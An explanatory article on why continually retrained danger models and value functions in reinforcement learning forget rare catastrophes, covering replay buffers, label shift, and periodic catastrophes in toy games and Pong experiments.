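# How continually retrained danger models forget the dangers an agent has learned to avoid

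## Danger models, replay memory and forgetting

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Trial and error is a bad way to learn about accidents, so some designers add a danger model, a second learned component that estimates how likely a situation is to end in disaster. They use its estimates to penalise or block the agent's riskier choices. Many danger models keep training while the agent does. Once the agent has learned to avoid dangerous situations, its new data contain almost none of them, and a neural network that trains on such data can lose the ability to recognise danger.

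### A robot near a ledge

In a simple example, a robot collects parcels on a raised loading platform, a row of ten tiles numbered 0 to 9 with a drop past tile 9. At each time step the robot is in some state (here, the tile it stands on) and takes an action (forward or back). It then reaches a new state and receives a numerical reward, which is 1 for a step that yields a parcel and minus 10 for a fall. A fall also ends the episode, meaning one run from start to finish. Parcels pile up near the ledge, so the tiles with the most parcels are also the riskiest.

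The robot's policy is the rule by which it chooses an action in each state. A good policy looks beyond the next reward to the return, the sum of all later rewards with distant ones counted for less. Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning*, write the return from time $t$ as

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a point that arrives ten steps late counts for about 0.35 of a point. The value of an action in a state is the return the agent can expect if it takes that action and then follows its policy.

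### Q-learning with a table

Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, estimates these action values for the best possible policy, and it needs no map of the environment to do so. The simplest version keeps a table with one entry, $Q(s,a)$, for every pair of state and action. After each step from state $s$ to state $s'$ with reward $r$, the agent changes one entry:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\,\big]$$

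The bracketed term is the update target, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far the old entry moves towards the target.

Suppose $\alpha = 0.5$ and all entries start at 0. The robot steps forward from tile 9 and falls. Nothing follows a fall, so the target is −10 and the entry for "forward at tile 9" becomes −5. After a second fall it is −7.5. If stepping forward from tile 8 earns a point, and the best action at tile 9 (turning back) is worth 4, the target for "forward at tile 8" is 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6. Stepping up to the edge still looks like a good move because the rule assumes that the robot will choose the best action once it gets there. As long as the wheels never slip, only the entry for "forward at tile 9" records the danger of the drop.

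The update rule in *Q-Learning* (Watkins and Dayan, 1992) changes only the entry for the state and action just tried. The robot can therefore work on tiles 0 to 8 for a million steps, and the entry for "forward at tile 9" will still be −7.5. The same paper proves that the table converges to the correct values, but one condition is that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. Our robot would have to keep walking off the ledge forever. A safe agent can't meet that condition, so it has to rely on the old warning staying in the table rather than on the convergence guarantee.

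Even an agent that stores what it learns in a table can forget. In *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Graham (2023) trained tabular Q-learning agents to reach a goal on a graph in as few steps as possible, trained them on a second task, and then retested them on the first. Their performance on the first task fell, by amounts that varied greatly between trials, because training on the second task overwrote the same table entries. An entry is lost only if the agent returns to it and learns something different. A robot that returns to the edge of an unchanged platform will find the same drop, so it will not unlearn the danger there.

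### Why a network is different

Tables stop being practical once the state is a camera image, since there are far too many possible images and the table treats each as unrelated to the rest. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the table with a neural network that reads the pixels of the screen and outputs an estimated value for each action. Their system, the deep Q-network or DQN, is the agent in much of the work on forgotten danger. Training adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ (its internal numbers) to shrink the squared gap between estimate and target:

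$$\big(\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta) - Q(s,a;\theta)\,\big)^2$$

The network uses the same weights for every state, so what it learns on tile 3 carries over to tile 4 without separate practice. This is the reason to use a network, but it also means that an update on tile 3 can change the estimate for tile 9. Suppose the robot now spends its time in the middle of the platform, where going forward is usually fine. Each update nudges the weights towards higher values for "forward", and some of that rise can spill over to the edge. No examples from the edge pull the estimate there back down. The estimate may not rise enough to matter, but nothing in the training prevents it from doing so.

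French (1997), in *Pseudo-recurrent connectionist networks*, put lookup tables and neural networks at opposite ends of a spectrum. Tables are completely stable when new information comes in, but they cannot generalise. Networks generalise well because their internal representations of different inputs overlap, but this overlap also lets new learning easily overwrite old learning.

### Catastrophic forgetting

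Catastrophic forgetting is a neural network's loss of earlier learning when it trains on new data that no longer contain the old cases. "Catastrophic" refers to how abrupt the loss is, not to accidents. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen demonstrated the effect in 1989 with simple arithmetic, and *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) reports their figures. They first trained a standard network on the 17 sums that involve adding one, from 1+1 up to 9+1 and 1+9, until it got them all right. They then trained it on the 17 sums that involve adding two. Within one to five passes, accuracy on the old sums fell from 100% to 20%. Five passes later it was 1%, and by the fifteenth pass the network got none of them right. Roger Ratcliff found the same kind of loss in 1990 across networks of several sizes and types.

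People also forget, but more slowly. McCloskey and Cohen drew on an older experiment by Barnes and Underwood, in which subjects learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives and then learned new adjectives for the same syllables. The subjects gradually forgot the first pairs.

French attributes the forgetting to changes in the network's weights. A network that has learned the first set of sums has found one combination of weights that works for all of them. Training on the second set changes the weights without any check that they still work for the first. Small changes can be enough to make the network get the old sums wrong.

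Two findings in the same review suggest that forgetting can be less severe than it appears. Networks that seem to have lost everything can sometimes relearn the old material very quickly, so part of the knowledge may remain, though later work showed that this is not always so. The interference can also disappear when the material is very regular and the network has already trained on a random sample of it. How much a network forgets thus depends on how its old and new cases are related. Quick relearning is of little help to the robot, because the examples it would relearn from are falls.

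The review *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) describes deep networks as almost completely lacking the human ability to add new skills without damaging old ones. In reinforcement learning, an agent can forget its first task without being given a second. *A reinforcement learning approach to rare trajectory sampling* (2020) explains that, within one unchanging problem, the mix of states the agent meets shifts every time its policy changes, and the targets shift every time its value estimates change. In *Measuring and Mitigating Interference in Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) built a measure of this interference for DQN and similar methods. Higher interference was correlated with less stable performance across a variety of network designs. This finding concerns the agent's value estimates, not a danger model.

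### Where the training examples come from

In French's 1997 paper, the ideal cure for forgetting is to store every old example safely and mix them all in with the new ones. He thought this was impossible outside artificial settings. Reinforcement learning agents use a less demanding version, a replay buffer, which is a store of past experience from which the training procedure draws its examples. There are three common ways to feed the network, and each handles a fall differently.

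An agent that trains online uses each experience for one update, as it happens, and then discards it. A robot that falls therefore learns from that fall only once.

A trailing window is a buffer of fixed size that discards its oldest entries first. Mnih and colleagues kept the most recent million frames of a training run of ten million, and drew batches of 32 from them at random. Replay itself is older (Long-Ji Lin described it in 1992). It lets each experience serve for many updates, and random draws break up the long runs of near-identical frames that an agent produces. Replay also dampens a feedback loop that Mnih and colleagues describe, in which an agent that currently prefers to move left collects data mostly from the left-hand side and can get stuck there. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015) adds that replay lets rare experience count for more than one update, and *Deep In-GPU Experience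 Replay* (2018) likewise treats it as a way to avoid forgetting a rare event immediately. But the robot's last fall stays in a million-entry window for only a million further steps and then drops out, however much it mattered. Mnih and colleagues acknowledged that their buffer does not distinguish important experiences from trivial ones. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, still describes replay in practice as storing the last $N$ examples and sampling them uniformly.

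The remaining option is to keep all past experience and sample from it. The fall then stays in memory, but uneventful entries keep accumulating, so each new batch is less and less likely to include the fall.

### Catastrophe states, danger states and the models that predict them

The vocabulary of danger comes largely from *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018). A catastrophe state is a state that someone has decided in advance the agent should never, or almost never, enter. For the robot, it is the ground below the platform. A danger state is one from which the agent can reach a catastrophe state within a few steps. If "a few" means fewer than three, tiles 8 and 9 are danger states.

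This notion of danger makes sense only because physical systems cannot jump from any state to any other. As Lipton and colleagues observe, a parked car cannot be underwater a second later. If any state could follow any other, every state would be dangerous. Their definition also assumes that the best policy rarely goes near the danger, which fits our robot less well because its parcels are piled by the ledge.

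A danger model is a learned estimate of how likely a state or action is to lead to catastrophe. In Lipton and colleagues' version, it is a neural network $F(s)$ that outputs the probability, between 0 and 1, of catastrophe within a set number of steps. Constrained reinforcement learning, where each step has a cost as well as a reward and the user sets a budget, uses a similar model called a cost critic. It estimates the sum of the costs still to come in an episode, which *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the cost-to-go. If a fall costs 1 and everything else costs 0, the two estimates are similar, except that the danger model covers only the next few steps and the cost critic covers the rest of the episode.

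Designers connect such a model to the agent in one of three ways. One is a penalty in the learning target, which becomes

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - \lambda F(s')$$

where $\lambda$, the fear factor, sets the weight of the penalty. Take the robot's step from tile 8 to tile 9, with its target of 4.6. If the danger model rates tile 9 at 0.6 and $\lambda$ is 10, the target falls to −1.4, and the robot learns to turn round before it reaches the edge. If further training wears the rating for tile 9 down to zero, the target climbs back to 4.6, and the agent's next updates will undo the lesson.

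Another way is to constrain total cost, so that the agent maximises its reward while keeping its expected cost at or below a threshold. This still allows some accidents, because the limit applies to the average. *ProSh* (2025) gives a small example with a threshold of 0.5, where the best permitted policy chooses between two actions with equal probability and its expected cost is exactly 0.5.

The danger model can also block the action. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) uses a learned critic to predict whether the system will stay safe over a fixed horizon, and a shield that changes an unsafe action as little as possible before it takes effect. Other blocking systems use a Blocker, a classifier that learns to imitate a human overseer's decisions to stop the agent. When the model blocks actions, one false negative (a dangerous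 case classified as safe) at tile 9 can be enough for a fall. An error in a penalty acts through the agent's value estimates, so it has to persist over many updates before the robot's behaviour changes.

### Three things that can forget

An agent with a danger model contains up to three learned parts that can lose track of the ledge.

The policy can forget. In some designs, such as actor-critic methods, it is a separate network, and it may drift back towards stepping forward even while the value estimates for that step remain very low.

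The value function can forget, and its estimate for "forward at tile 9" then gradually rises until the step looks like a good choice. In Q-learning, the policy takes the action with the highest estimate, so it goes wrong at the same moment.

The danger model can forget, so that its rating for the edge falls and the penalty or block disappears. A danger model like Lipton and colleagues' is more like McCloskey and Cohen's adding network than the agent is, because it is a classifier that learns from labelled examples. There is good reason to expect it to forget if its training data stop containing danger, so Lipton and colleagues' algorithm, intrinsic fear, gives its danger model a separate store of failures.

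All three failures look the same from the outside, because in each the robot walks off the ledge after a long time without a fall. Telling them apart requires testing each part on states near the edge. In their demonstrations of the problem, Lipton and colleagues counted the catastrophes of ordinary DQNs, which had no danger model, so their results are evidence about the value function and the policy derived from it.

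## How avoiding danger removes it from the training data

An agent's training examples follow its policy's visitation distribution, which is how often the policy visits each state. A robot that stays away from a ledge therefore collects no examples of it.

### The loop

In the first version of their paper, from November 2016, Lipton and colleagues set out the problem in three steps:

1. Training on a dataset D, which contains catastrophes, gives a policy that avoids them.
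2. That policy collects a new dataset D′, which contains few catastrophes or none.
3. Training on D′ gives a policy that meets catastrophes again.

For the robot on the loading platform, D contains some falls from tile 9, while D′ contains thousands of trips between tiles 0 and 7 and no falls. No data in D′ keeps the value of "forward at tile 9" low, though it may stay low anyway, so step 3 is possible but not certain. If the value drifts up far enough, the robot falls, the falls enter the data, and the loop starts again. The DQNs in Lipton and colleagues' experiments repeatedly returned to their catastrophes.

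A danger model adds a link to the agent's loop. The model learns from the data D, its penalty or block keeps the policy away from the edge, and it then trains on the resulting data D′. The better it works, the fewer examples it gets of the dangers it has to recognise. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* describes this loop for a walking robot. As the policy improves, falls become rare, and the predictor can overfit to the current stage of training and forget failures it saw earlier. The paper gives this as a reason for a design choice, not as a measured result.

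### Why every way of drawing data runs short of danger

Lipton and colleagues argue that states the policy no longer visits eventually shrink to a vanishing share of the training data, whether the network trains online, from a trailing window or from all past experience. How quickly this happens varies greatly among the three methods.

*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment in which a human blocked an agent playing Pong whenever it tried to enter a forbidden zone. About 1 observation in 166 was a catastrophe during human oversight, compared with about 1 in 100,000 once the agent had learned to avoid the zone. The agent did not use a replay buffer, so the example that follows is an illustration. It applies these two rates to a window of one million steps and batches of 32, the sizes that Mnih and colleagues used for DQN.

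With online training, one update in 166 comes from a dangerous example at first, and later one in 100,000.

With the trailing window, the buffer holds about 6,000 dangerous examples early on and about 10 later. About one batch in 5 contains a dangerous example at first, and about one in 3,100 does later. Half a million steps after the agent has learned to avoid the danger, about 3,000 of the early examples are still in the buffer, so a training run that ends at that point may show no problem. If the agent then becomes ten times more careful again, the window holds one dangerous example on average, and if catastrophes occur independently, more than a third of such windows hold none.

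A larger window delays this but doesn't change how many times the model trains on each stored step. If training draws one batch of 32 per step, each stored step is drawn about 32 times on average before it drops out, whatever the size of the window. A window ten times larger spreads those 32 draws over ten times as long.

Keeping every example is the strongest of these options. Suppose the agent spends its first million steps at the early rate and every later step at the late rate. After 10 million steps, memory holds about 6,100 dangerous examples, and one turns up every 51 batches. After 100 million steps it holds about 7,000, and one turns up every 450 batches. A single fall at step one million is drawn about 74 times by step 10 million and another 74 times by step 100 million, so each further 74 draws take ten times as long as the last. The dangerous share of memory keeps shrinking towards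 1 in 100,000, as Lipton and colleagues' argument requires. But the old falls still contribute to the training loss, and a network with enough capacity could go on classifying a few thousand rare examples correctly, so the argument is weaker against this option than against the window.

Rarity also makes each update less reliable. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, study a learner for which the ordinary examples' contributions to the weight update average to zero but still add noise, so only the rare critical examples determine the update's expected direction. Under one further assumption, Liu and Feng prove that estimating the update from every example gives at least $1/\rho$ times the variance of an estimate that ignores the ordinary examples' contributions, where $\rho$ is the share of critical examples. At the Pong rates, this factor is 166 early and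 100,000 later.

Liu and Feng defend the assumption that, near the start of training, ordinary and critical examples affect a network's weights equally strongly. This fits a trained danger model badly because examples the model already classifies well barely change its weights, so the true factor there is probably much smaller. Their argument is also about learning from rare events, not about forgetting what a model has learned. Their remark that near misses are informative too is more useful here, because a robot that turns back at tile 7 supplies neither falls nor near misses.

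A danger model can go wrong through interference, a change in the ratio of safe to dangerous examples, or a change in what the labels mean. Scarce examples alone do not explain how the model goes wrong, and each of these mechanisms needs a different repair.

### Interference from safe examples

A typical danger model computes a score $z(s)$ for each state and converts it into a probability $F(s)$ between 0 and 1. When a safe example $x$ comes up, training lowers its score, and the shared weights move the score of some other state $s$ as well. For the standard classification loss, the change is approximately

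$$\Delta z(s) \approx -\,\eta\,F(x)\,\nabla z(x)\cdot\nabla z(s)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and the dot product measures how far the two states depend on the same weights. In a lookup table the product is zero for any two different states. In a network it usually is not, and where it is positive, each safe example pulls the rating of the dangerous state down.

The factor $F(x)$ limits the interference. A safe state that the model already rates at 0.001 causes 300 times less of it than one rated at 0.3. Most of the interference therefore comes from safe states that the model still rates as somewhat dangerous, and these tend to resemble dangerous states.

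Suppose the robot now turns back at tile 7, which is safe but which the model rates at 0.3. Repeated safe visits lower that rating to 0.01. Suppose these updates shift the scores of all tiles equally. If the score rises by 1 from each tile to the next, the rating of tile 9 falls from 0.76 to 0.07, and the model no longer warns about it. If the score rises by 5 per tile, the rating of tile 9 falls only from 0.9999 to 0.995, which makes no practical difference. A model that separates danger sharply from its surroundings can go through a lot of safe training before it forgets the danger.

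Real updates will not shift every score equally, and some designs keep changing the weights after the safe examples have stopped doing so. The walking robot's critic, for example, uses weight decay, a common penalty that pulls all weights towards zero. Without dangerous examples, nothing restores the weights that served only to recognise a fall.

Interference ends if the model stops training, and it does no harm if safe and dangerous states depend on separate weights. There is little direct evidence of interference in danger models. *Look Before You Leap* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) splits the replay buffer into safe and unsafe parts to prevent catastrophic forgetting. Its human-intervention baseline uses the same split, so the results do not show how much the split helped.

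A danger model can also misjudge a state that it never learned about. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes a safety critic for a robot that handles a bag. The critic learns from data that a cautious safety policy collected, and that policy may never grasp the bag. In use, the critic has to judge a different policy that is trying to complete the task, for example by dragging the bag along a table. Because of the safety policy's avoidance, the critic has rarely or never trained on such actions. But no earlier version of the critic judged them well either, so there was nothing to forget. Distinguishing forgetting from never having learned requires saved copies of the model from earlier in training.

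### A change in the ratio of safe to dangerous examples

Some dangerous states look like safe ones. In poor light, the camera's view from tile 8 may be hard to tell from the view at tile 6. A classifier then has to weigh how well the image fits each possibility against how common each possibility is. Bayes' rule gives the correct weighting. If $\pi$ is the share of dangerous examples in the training data and $x$ is what the model sees, then

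$$P(\text{danger}\mid x)=\frac{\pi\,p(x\mid\text{danger})}{\pi\,p(x\mid\text{danger})+(1-\pi)\,p(x\mid\text{safe})}$$

Take an image that is 100 times likelier under danger than under safety. Assume that the images within each class stay the same, so that dangerous states look as they always did, safe states look as they always did, and only the ratio between the two changes. A model that fits its training data well will then give that one image the following ratings:

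| Share of dangerous examples | Rating of the same image |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.99 |
| 1 in 166 | 0.38 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.001 |

With a fear factor of 10, the penalty for entering this state drops from 9.9 points with balanced data to about 0.1 when one example in 10,000 is a danger. A system that blocks any action rated above 0.5 would stop the robot only in the case shown in the first row.

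The model's rating of 0.01 is accurate for the data it trains on, so it doesn't show that the model has lost any knowledge. Only about 1 in 100 of the states the current policy visits that look this way are dangerous. The problem is that the designer uses this rating for a penalty meant to reflect what would happen if the agent went back to the edge. A policy that went back would meet dangerous states at the old rate.

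This also makes the fault easier to repair than interference. All the ratings have shrunk, but their order hasn't changed, so the image still gets a higher rating than an ordinary one. A designer who knows how far the ratio has moved can lower the blocking threshold or rescale the odds without collecting any new falls. The designer can also hold the ratio steady by drawing a fixed share of every batch from stored failures.

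The assumption about stable images will often fail as the agent learns. If the robot becomes skilled enough to work right beside the ledge, the safe examples will include views of the edge, and the rating of such views will fall further than the table shows. If it keeps to the middle of the platform, the safe examples will look less like danger than before, and the rating will fall less than the table shows.

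Overall accuracy doesn't reveal any of this. If one state in 10,000 is dangerous, a model that labels every state safe is right 99.99% of the time. *Uncertainty-Guided Label Rebalancing for CPS Safety Monitoring* (2026), on safety monitors for machines such as drones, also notes that a predictor can be highly accurate overall and still miss the critical unsafe states.

The ratio of dangerous to safe states in the training data stops mattering once the two look different enough. If no safe state ever produces the image, $p(x\mid\text{safe})$ is zero and the correct rating is 1 at any share of danger above zero. If safe states do produce it, but 100 million times less often than dangerous ones, the correct rating is still 0.9999 when one state in 10,000 is dangerous.

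### Labels that depend on the policy's skill

Often the meaning of "dangerous" changes along with the examples. By Lipton and colleagues' definition, tile 8 is dangerous for every robot, whatever its skill. Their algorithm, however, has to label states from experience. It labels the last few states before a catastrophe as dangerous, and labels states as safe when the agent gets through them without a catastrophe soon after. It therefore labels tile 8 as dangerous when the robot falls but as safe when the robot turns round.

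Suppose a clumsy robot falls soon after 4 in 10 of its visits to tile 8. A model that fits those labels rates the tile at 0.4. Later the robot learns to turn reliably and falls after only 1 visit in 1,000, so the retrained model's rating drops to 0.001. Both ratings are correct because they depend on the robot's skill at the time, even though the platform hasn't changed. But the penalty that taught the robot to turn has almost vanished. If the robot's skill depended on that penalty, it may fade too.

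The walking robot's critic uses labels of this kind. A state counts as safe if no fall follows within a fixed number of steps in that run. The designers give an unsafe label less weight when the fall comes later, because a later fall is weaker evidence that the state was unsafe. They give every safe label full weight, even though narrowly avoiding a fall is weak evidence that a state is safe.

The shield also corrects the robot's actions during training. When it rescues the robot from a dangerous state, that state can therefore be labeled safe in the data, and a better shield produces more such labels. A critic trained only on data collected behind a perfect shield would never see an unsafe label, so it would learn to predict that the shield is unnecessary.

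*Feasible Actor-Critic* (Ma, Guan and colleagues, 2021) separates states that are unsafe under the current policy from states that are unsafe under any policy. Its example is emergency braking. A car that can slow down by at most 5 metres per second squared needs at least $v^2/10$ metres to stop from a speed of $v$ metres per second, which is 40 metres at 20 metres per second. If an obstacle is 30 metres ahead at that speed, every driver hits it, so the state is always labelled dangerous. If the obstacle is 60 metres ahead, the car hits it only when the driver brakes too late, so the label depends on who is driving.

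A designer could avoid shifting labels by marking only the states from which a catastrophe is unavoidable, but those warnings would come too late to help. Useful warnings cover states where a catastrophe is likely but still avoidable, and the outcome in those states depends on the agent's skill, so their labels shift as that skill changes.

In *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict how many steps separate a state from an unsafe one and fed its output to the agent as an extra input. In their experiment, the agent did better when the model learned from runs by many past policies than when it learned only from the current policy's runs. Mani and colleagues offer two explanations: past policies had covered more of the environment, and estimates tied to the current policy fluctuate whenever that policy changes.

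The comparison does not distinguish between these explanations, and it measured the agent's performance rather than the accuracy of the danger estimates. Their implementation also moves partway back towards training on the current policy's data. For agents that learn only from fresh experience, the model's buffer discards samples from older policies to keep the data relevant to the current one. The buffer is again a trailing window, so old failures eventually drop out of it.

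Keeping old failures in the training data permanently does not fully solve the problem either. Their labels date from when the robot was less skilled, so a model that keeps training on them may go on treating tile 8 as deadly long after the robot can handle it. This error is safer than treating a dangerous tile as safe, but it means the robot delivers fewer parcels.

Labels stay fixed when they describe the situation itself. Mani and colleagues give the example of driving in the wrong lane of a two-lane road, which is unsafe no matter who is driving. A human overseer's label marking an action as unacceptable also need not change as the agent improves.

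The braking example avoids nearly all of these problems if the designer defines danger as being too close to stop. Distance and speed determine the label, no safe state has the same readings as a dangerous one, and a model that stops training after it has learned the boundary cannot lose it to interference. But a designer who knows the boundary that well can write down the formula and doesn't need a learned model. Learned danger models are most useful when nobody can write the formula, and in those cases a designer has less reason to expect stable labels or a clean separation between safe and dangerous states.

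## Periodic catastrophes in agents that keep learning

Most experiments on forgotten danger study ordinary agents that have no danger model. Their main finding is periodic catastrophes, which keep recurring during training after the agent has learned to avoid them. Lipton and colleagues demonstrated them in two small games, and Saunders and colleagues looked for the cause in Pong. Both studied the agent's own value function or policy.

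### Adventure Seeker

In Adventure Seeker, a player stands on a hill that slopes up to the right. The player's position $s$ is a number between 0 and 1, and each episode starts at a random point between 0.25 and 0.75. At each turn the player moves 0.01 to the left or right, and the game adds random noise about as large as the step itself:

$$s_{t+1} = s_t + 0.01\,a_t + \eta, \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\ 0.01^2)$$

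Here $a_t$ is +1 for right and −1 for left. The reward at each turn equals the player's position. A player who goes past either edge falls off, which ends the episode and all further reward.

The best rule is to go right below a single threshold and left above it. From 0.99, a step right lands on average at the edge, so the player falls half the time. The risk of falling is about 2.3% from 0.97 and about 1 in 30,000 from 0.95. Going right instead of left raises the next reward by only 0.02, while staying alive near the top is worth about 95 points with a discount factor of 0.99. Going right is therefore worthwhile at 0.95, where the risk lowers the expected return by about 0.003 points, but not at 0.97, where the reduction is about 2 points. The threshold lies a few hundredths below the edge.

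Lipton and colleagues trained DQNs with one hidden layer of 128 units on this game. The networks quickly found a nearly optimal threshold, but as training continued, they swung between that threshold and always moving right. In every run, the number of falls per turn soon settled at a constant level, and more training did not reduce it. This happened both with online training and with a replay buffer.

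The two policies are similar, because moving right is correct on about 95% of the hill. An agent that gets only the last few steps wrong will always move right, and it falls about once every 50 turns. These falls are hard to detect from its average reward, because it still earns about 0.73 per turn, compared with about 0.95 for a player who hovers at the threshold.

These results fit the loop, but they don't establish that missing data caused the swings. A player at the threshold is only a few steps from the edge, so its data keep including positions close to the drop. Moves to the right from those positions are scarce, because the agent makes them only when it occasionally moves at random. New falls also kept entering the data, since the falls continued at a constant rate. Lipton and colleagues also tried memory methods that sample failures more often, and these did not improve on the plain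 DQN. They give this comparison one sentence and no figures, so it is only weak evidence that a shortage of failures isn't the whole explanation.

### Cart-Pole

Cart-Pole is a standard test problem in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole on top of it. The agent observes four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. It earns 1 point for every time step in which the pole stays up and the cart stays on the screen. The agent can fail in four ways, because the pole can fall to either side and the cart can run off either side of the screen.

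A perfect policy never drops the pole, but here too the DQNs settled into a constant rate of catastrophes. In the 2016 version of the paper, a DQN typically suffered 4,000 to 5,000 catastrophes. Some agents with intrinsic fear survived for millions of steps with a few hundred, so an agent can do the task without failing that often. The plain DQN's total includes the many episodes at the start of training, none of which lasted even 20 steps. The steady rate is therefore better evidence of periodic catastrophes than the total.

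In Adventure Seeker, the player gets more reward at greater heights, which encourages it to move towards the edge. Cart-Pole has no such incentive, since every safe state gives the same reward of 1 point. The DQNs still kept failing at Cart-Pole, so an agent can return to a catastrophe even when the reward doesn't encourage it to.

Both games are tiny. Lipton and colleagues concede that they have results only on toy problems, though they expect similar dynamics in larger ones. One of their examples is a robot barber that receives more reward for a closer shave but learns nothing from that reward about the danger of cutting the customer by going slightly closer than the best shave.

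### The Pong learning-rate test

When the plain DQN fell in either game, it lost only the reward it would have earned by continuing. A designer might reasonably expect a large penalty for falling to solve the problem.

In a Pong experiment, Saunders and colleagues defined a catastrophe as the agent's paddle going near the bottom of the screen. They set the penalty higher than the best total return the agent could earn in an episode, so no later gain could make a catastrophe worthwhile. At first, a human blocked every catastrophic action. After that, the agent could take such actions and received the penalty each time. It learned to avoid most of them, but the catastrophe rate levelled off above zero.

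To find out why, they examined a second agent that received the same penalty but also had a Blocker, which stopped every catastrophic action before it took effect. The agent used A3C, which trains a policy network directly on fresh experience. Once trained, it attempted a catastrophe roughly once every 100 episodes.

An A3C policy gives each action a probability and then draws one at random, so the agent could attempt some catastrophes by chance. It could also attempt them because it has forgotten the danger. To separate these causes, the researchers either let the agent draw its actions at random or made it always take the most probable one, and they either left learning on or set the learning rate to zero. The table gives attempted catastrophes per episode, with standard errors in brackets.

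| How the agent chose actions | Learning on | Learning off |
|---|---|---|
| At random, by the policy's probabilities | 0.012 (0.004) | 0.003 (0.001) |
| Always the most probable action | 0.079 (0.017) | 0 (0) |

The agent in the bottom-left cell always takes its most probable action, so it attempts a catastrophe only when its network ranks the catastrophic action first. This happened about once every 13 episodes, and bad luck cannot explain it. Luck plays some part in the top row, because the agent there still made an attempt about once every 330 episodes with learning off.

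The right-hand column also shows that the agent had properly learned to avoid the zone. With its weights frozen and its actions fixed, it made no attempts to enter. This result depends on when learning stopped, since an agent frozen during a lapse would keep making the same mistake.

Saunders and colleagues then examined the policy network of the regular agent after it had mastered the game. The probability it gave to a catastrophic action kept varying between one in a billion and three in ten. When the probability was high, the agent would soon try the action again, receive the penalty and relearn to avoid it. They conclude that the results strongly suggest catastrophic forgetting.

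The evidence is more uneven than the table suggests. With random choice, the gap between learning on and learning off is only about twice its standard error. The gap is more than four times its standard error with fixed choice, but A3C's update rule assumes that the agent draws its actions from its policy, so an agent that always takes the top action trains on data the rule was not designed for. This may be why the fixed-choice agent made more than six times as many attempts as the randomised agent, and some of those attempts may have little to do with forgetting.

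The larger gap in the argument is that a learning rate of zero stops every kind of change to the network at once. It stops interference from safe examples, but also noisy updates, any general instability of the learner, and the effect of the entropy bonus, a term in this agent's training that rewards it for keeping its choices random. The test therefore shows that continued learning brings the catastrophes back, but not which part of learning does it. A more specific test would leave learning on and give the agent a steady supply of catastrophic examples. If the catastrophes then stopped, the lack of these examples would be the cause.

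### Other faults that continued learning can cause

Q-learning tends to overestimate values because its target uses the highest of several noisy estimates. Suppose two actions are both worth 10, and each estimate is independently 9 or 11 with equal probability. The higher estimate is 11 three times out of four, so the target averages 10.5. Further updates pass the excess back to earlier states. In Adventure Seeker, this could make positions near the edge look better than they are. It could not directly raise the target for the fatal step, because a fall ends the episode and that target contains no maximum.

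A3C does not use this maximum, so the bias cannot account for the Pong results. Saunders and colleagues also ran a Space Invaders agent with Double DQN, a variant designed to reduce overestimation, and its catastrophes did not stop either. But that agent's rewards were all +1 or −1, which kept the penalty for a catastrophe too small to outweigh the rewards from the rest of the game. The agent may have repeated catastrophes because doing so earned it more reward overall.

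Policy churn is a more serious rival explanation. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) found that a DQN on Atari games changes its preferred action in a large fraction of states within a few updates. They checked that churn was not specific to one algorithm or environment, and they think noisy updates to deep networks are the most likely cause. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) describes how each small batch changes the network's outputs for states outside the batch, and how changes in the value estimates and changes in the policy then cause further changes in each other.

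Churn acts much faster than the loss of old falls from a million-step window, so it could make an agent fall again soon after its last fall, while that fall is still in the buffer. It would also produce a roughly constant death rate, as Lipton and colleagues observed. Churn therefore explains the Adventure Seeker results at least as well as missing data does.

Churn explains Pong less well, because it flips a choice most easily when two actions look almost equally good, and the penalty in Pong was large enough to make their values very different. The probability in Pong moved by a factor of 300 million, which probably took many updates in the same direction unless the two extremes come from different situations on the screen.

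Churn and forgetting can also work together, since churn can start a drift that only fresh examples of danger would correct. Schaul and colleagues suggest that churn may be useful as a form of exploration, but an agent near a ledge is in danger if it tries actions it had rejected.

Another possible cause is loss of plasticity, a network's declining ability to learn after long training. In *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Rainbow, an improved descendant of DQN, played a repeating sequence of Atari games, and its performance at Alien got worse on successive visits. Agents that use PPO, a popular method that learns from fresh experience, can collapse within a single task. In *Maintaining Plasticity in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a simulated drone learned to hover in wind, but its policy collapsed after 10 million steps as more of its network's units went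 dormant. Agents trained with a penalty on large weights did not collapse. Across 40 runs in *Addressing Loss of Plasticity and Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2024), a different optimiser (the rule that turns errors into weight changes) also prevented the collapse.

Researchers still disagree about the mechanism. *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists poorer internal features, a sharper loss landscape and dormant units as existing explanations, and also links the problem to how widely the policy spreads its actions. In *No Representation, No Trust* (2024), which studied PPO on Atari games and simulated robots, the policy collapsed regardless of how good the value estimates were.

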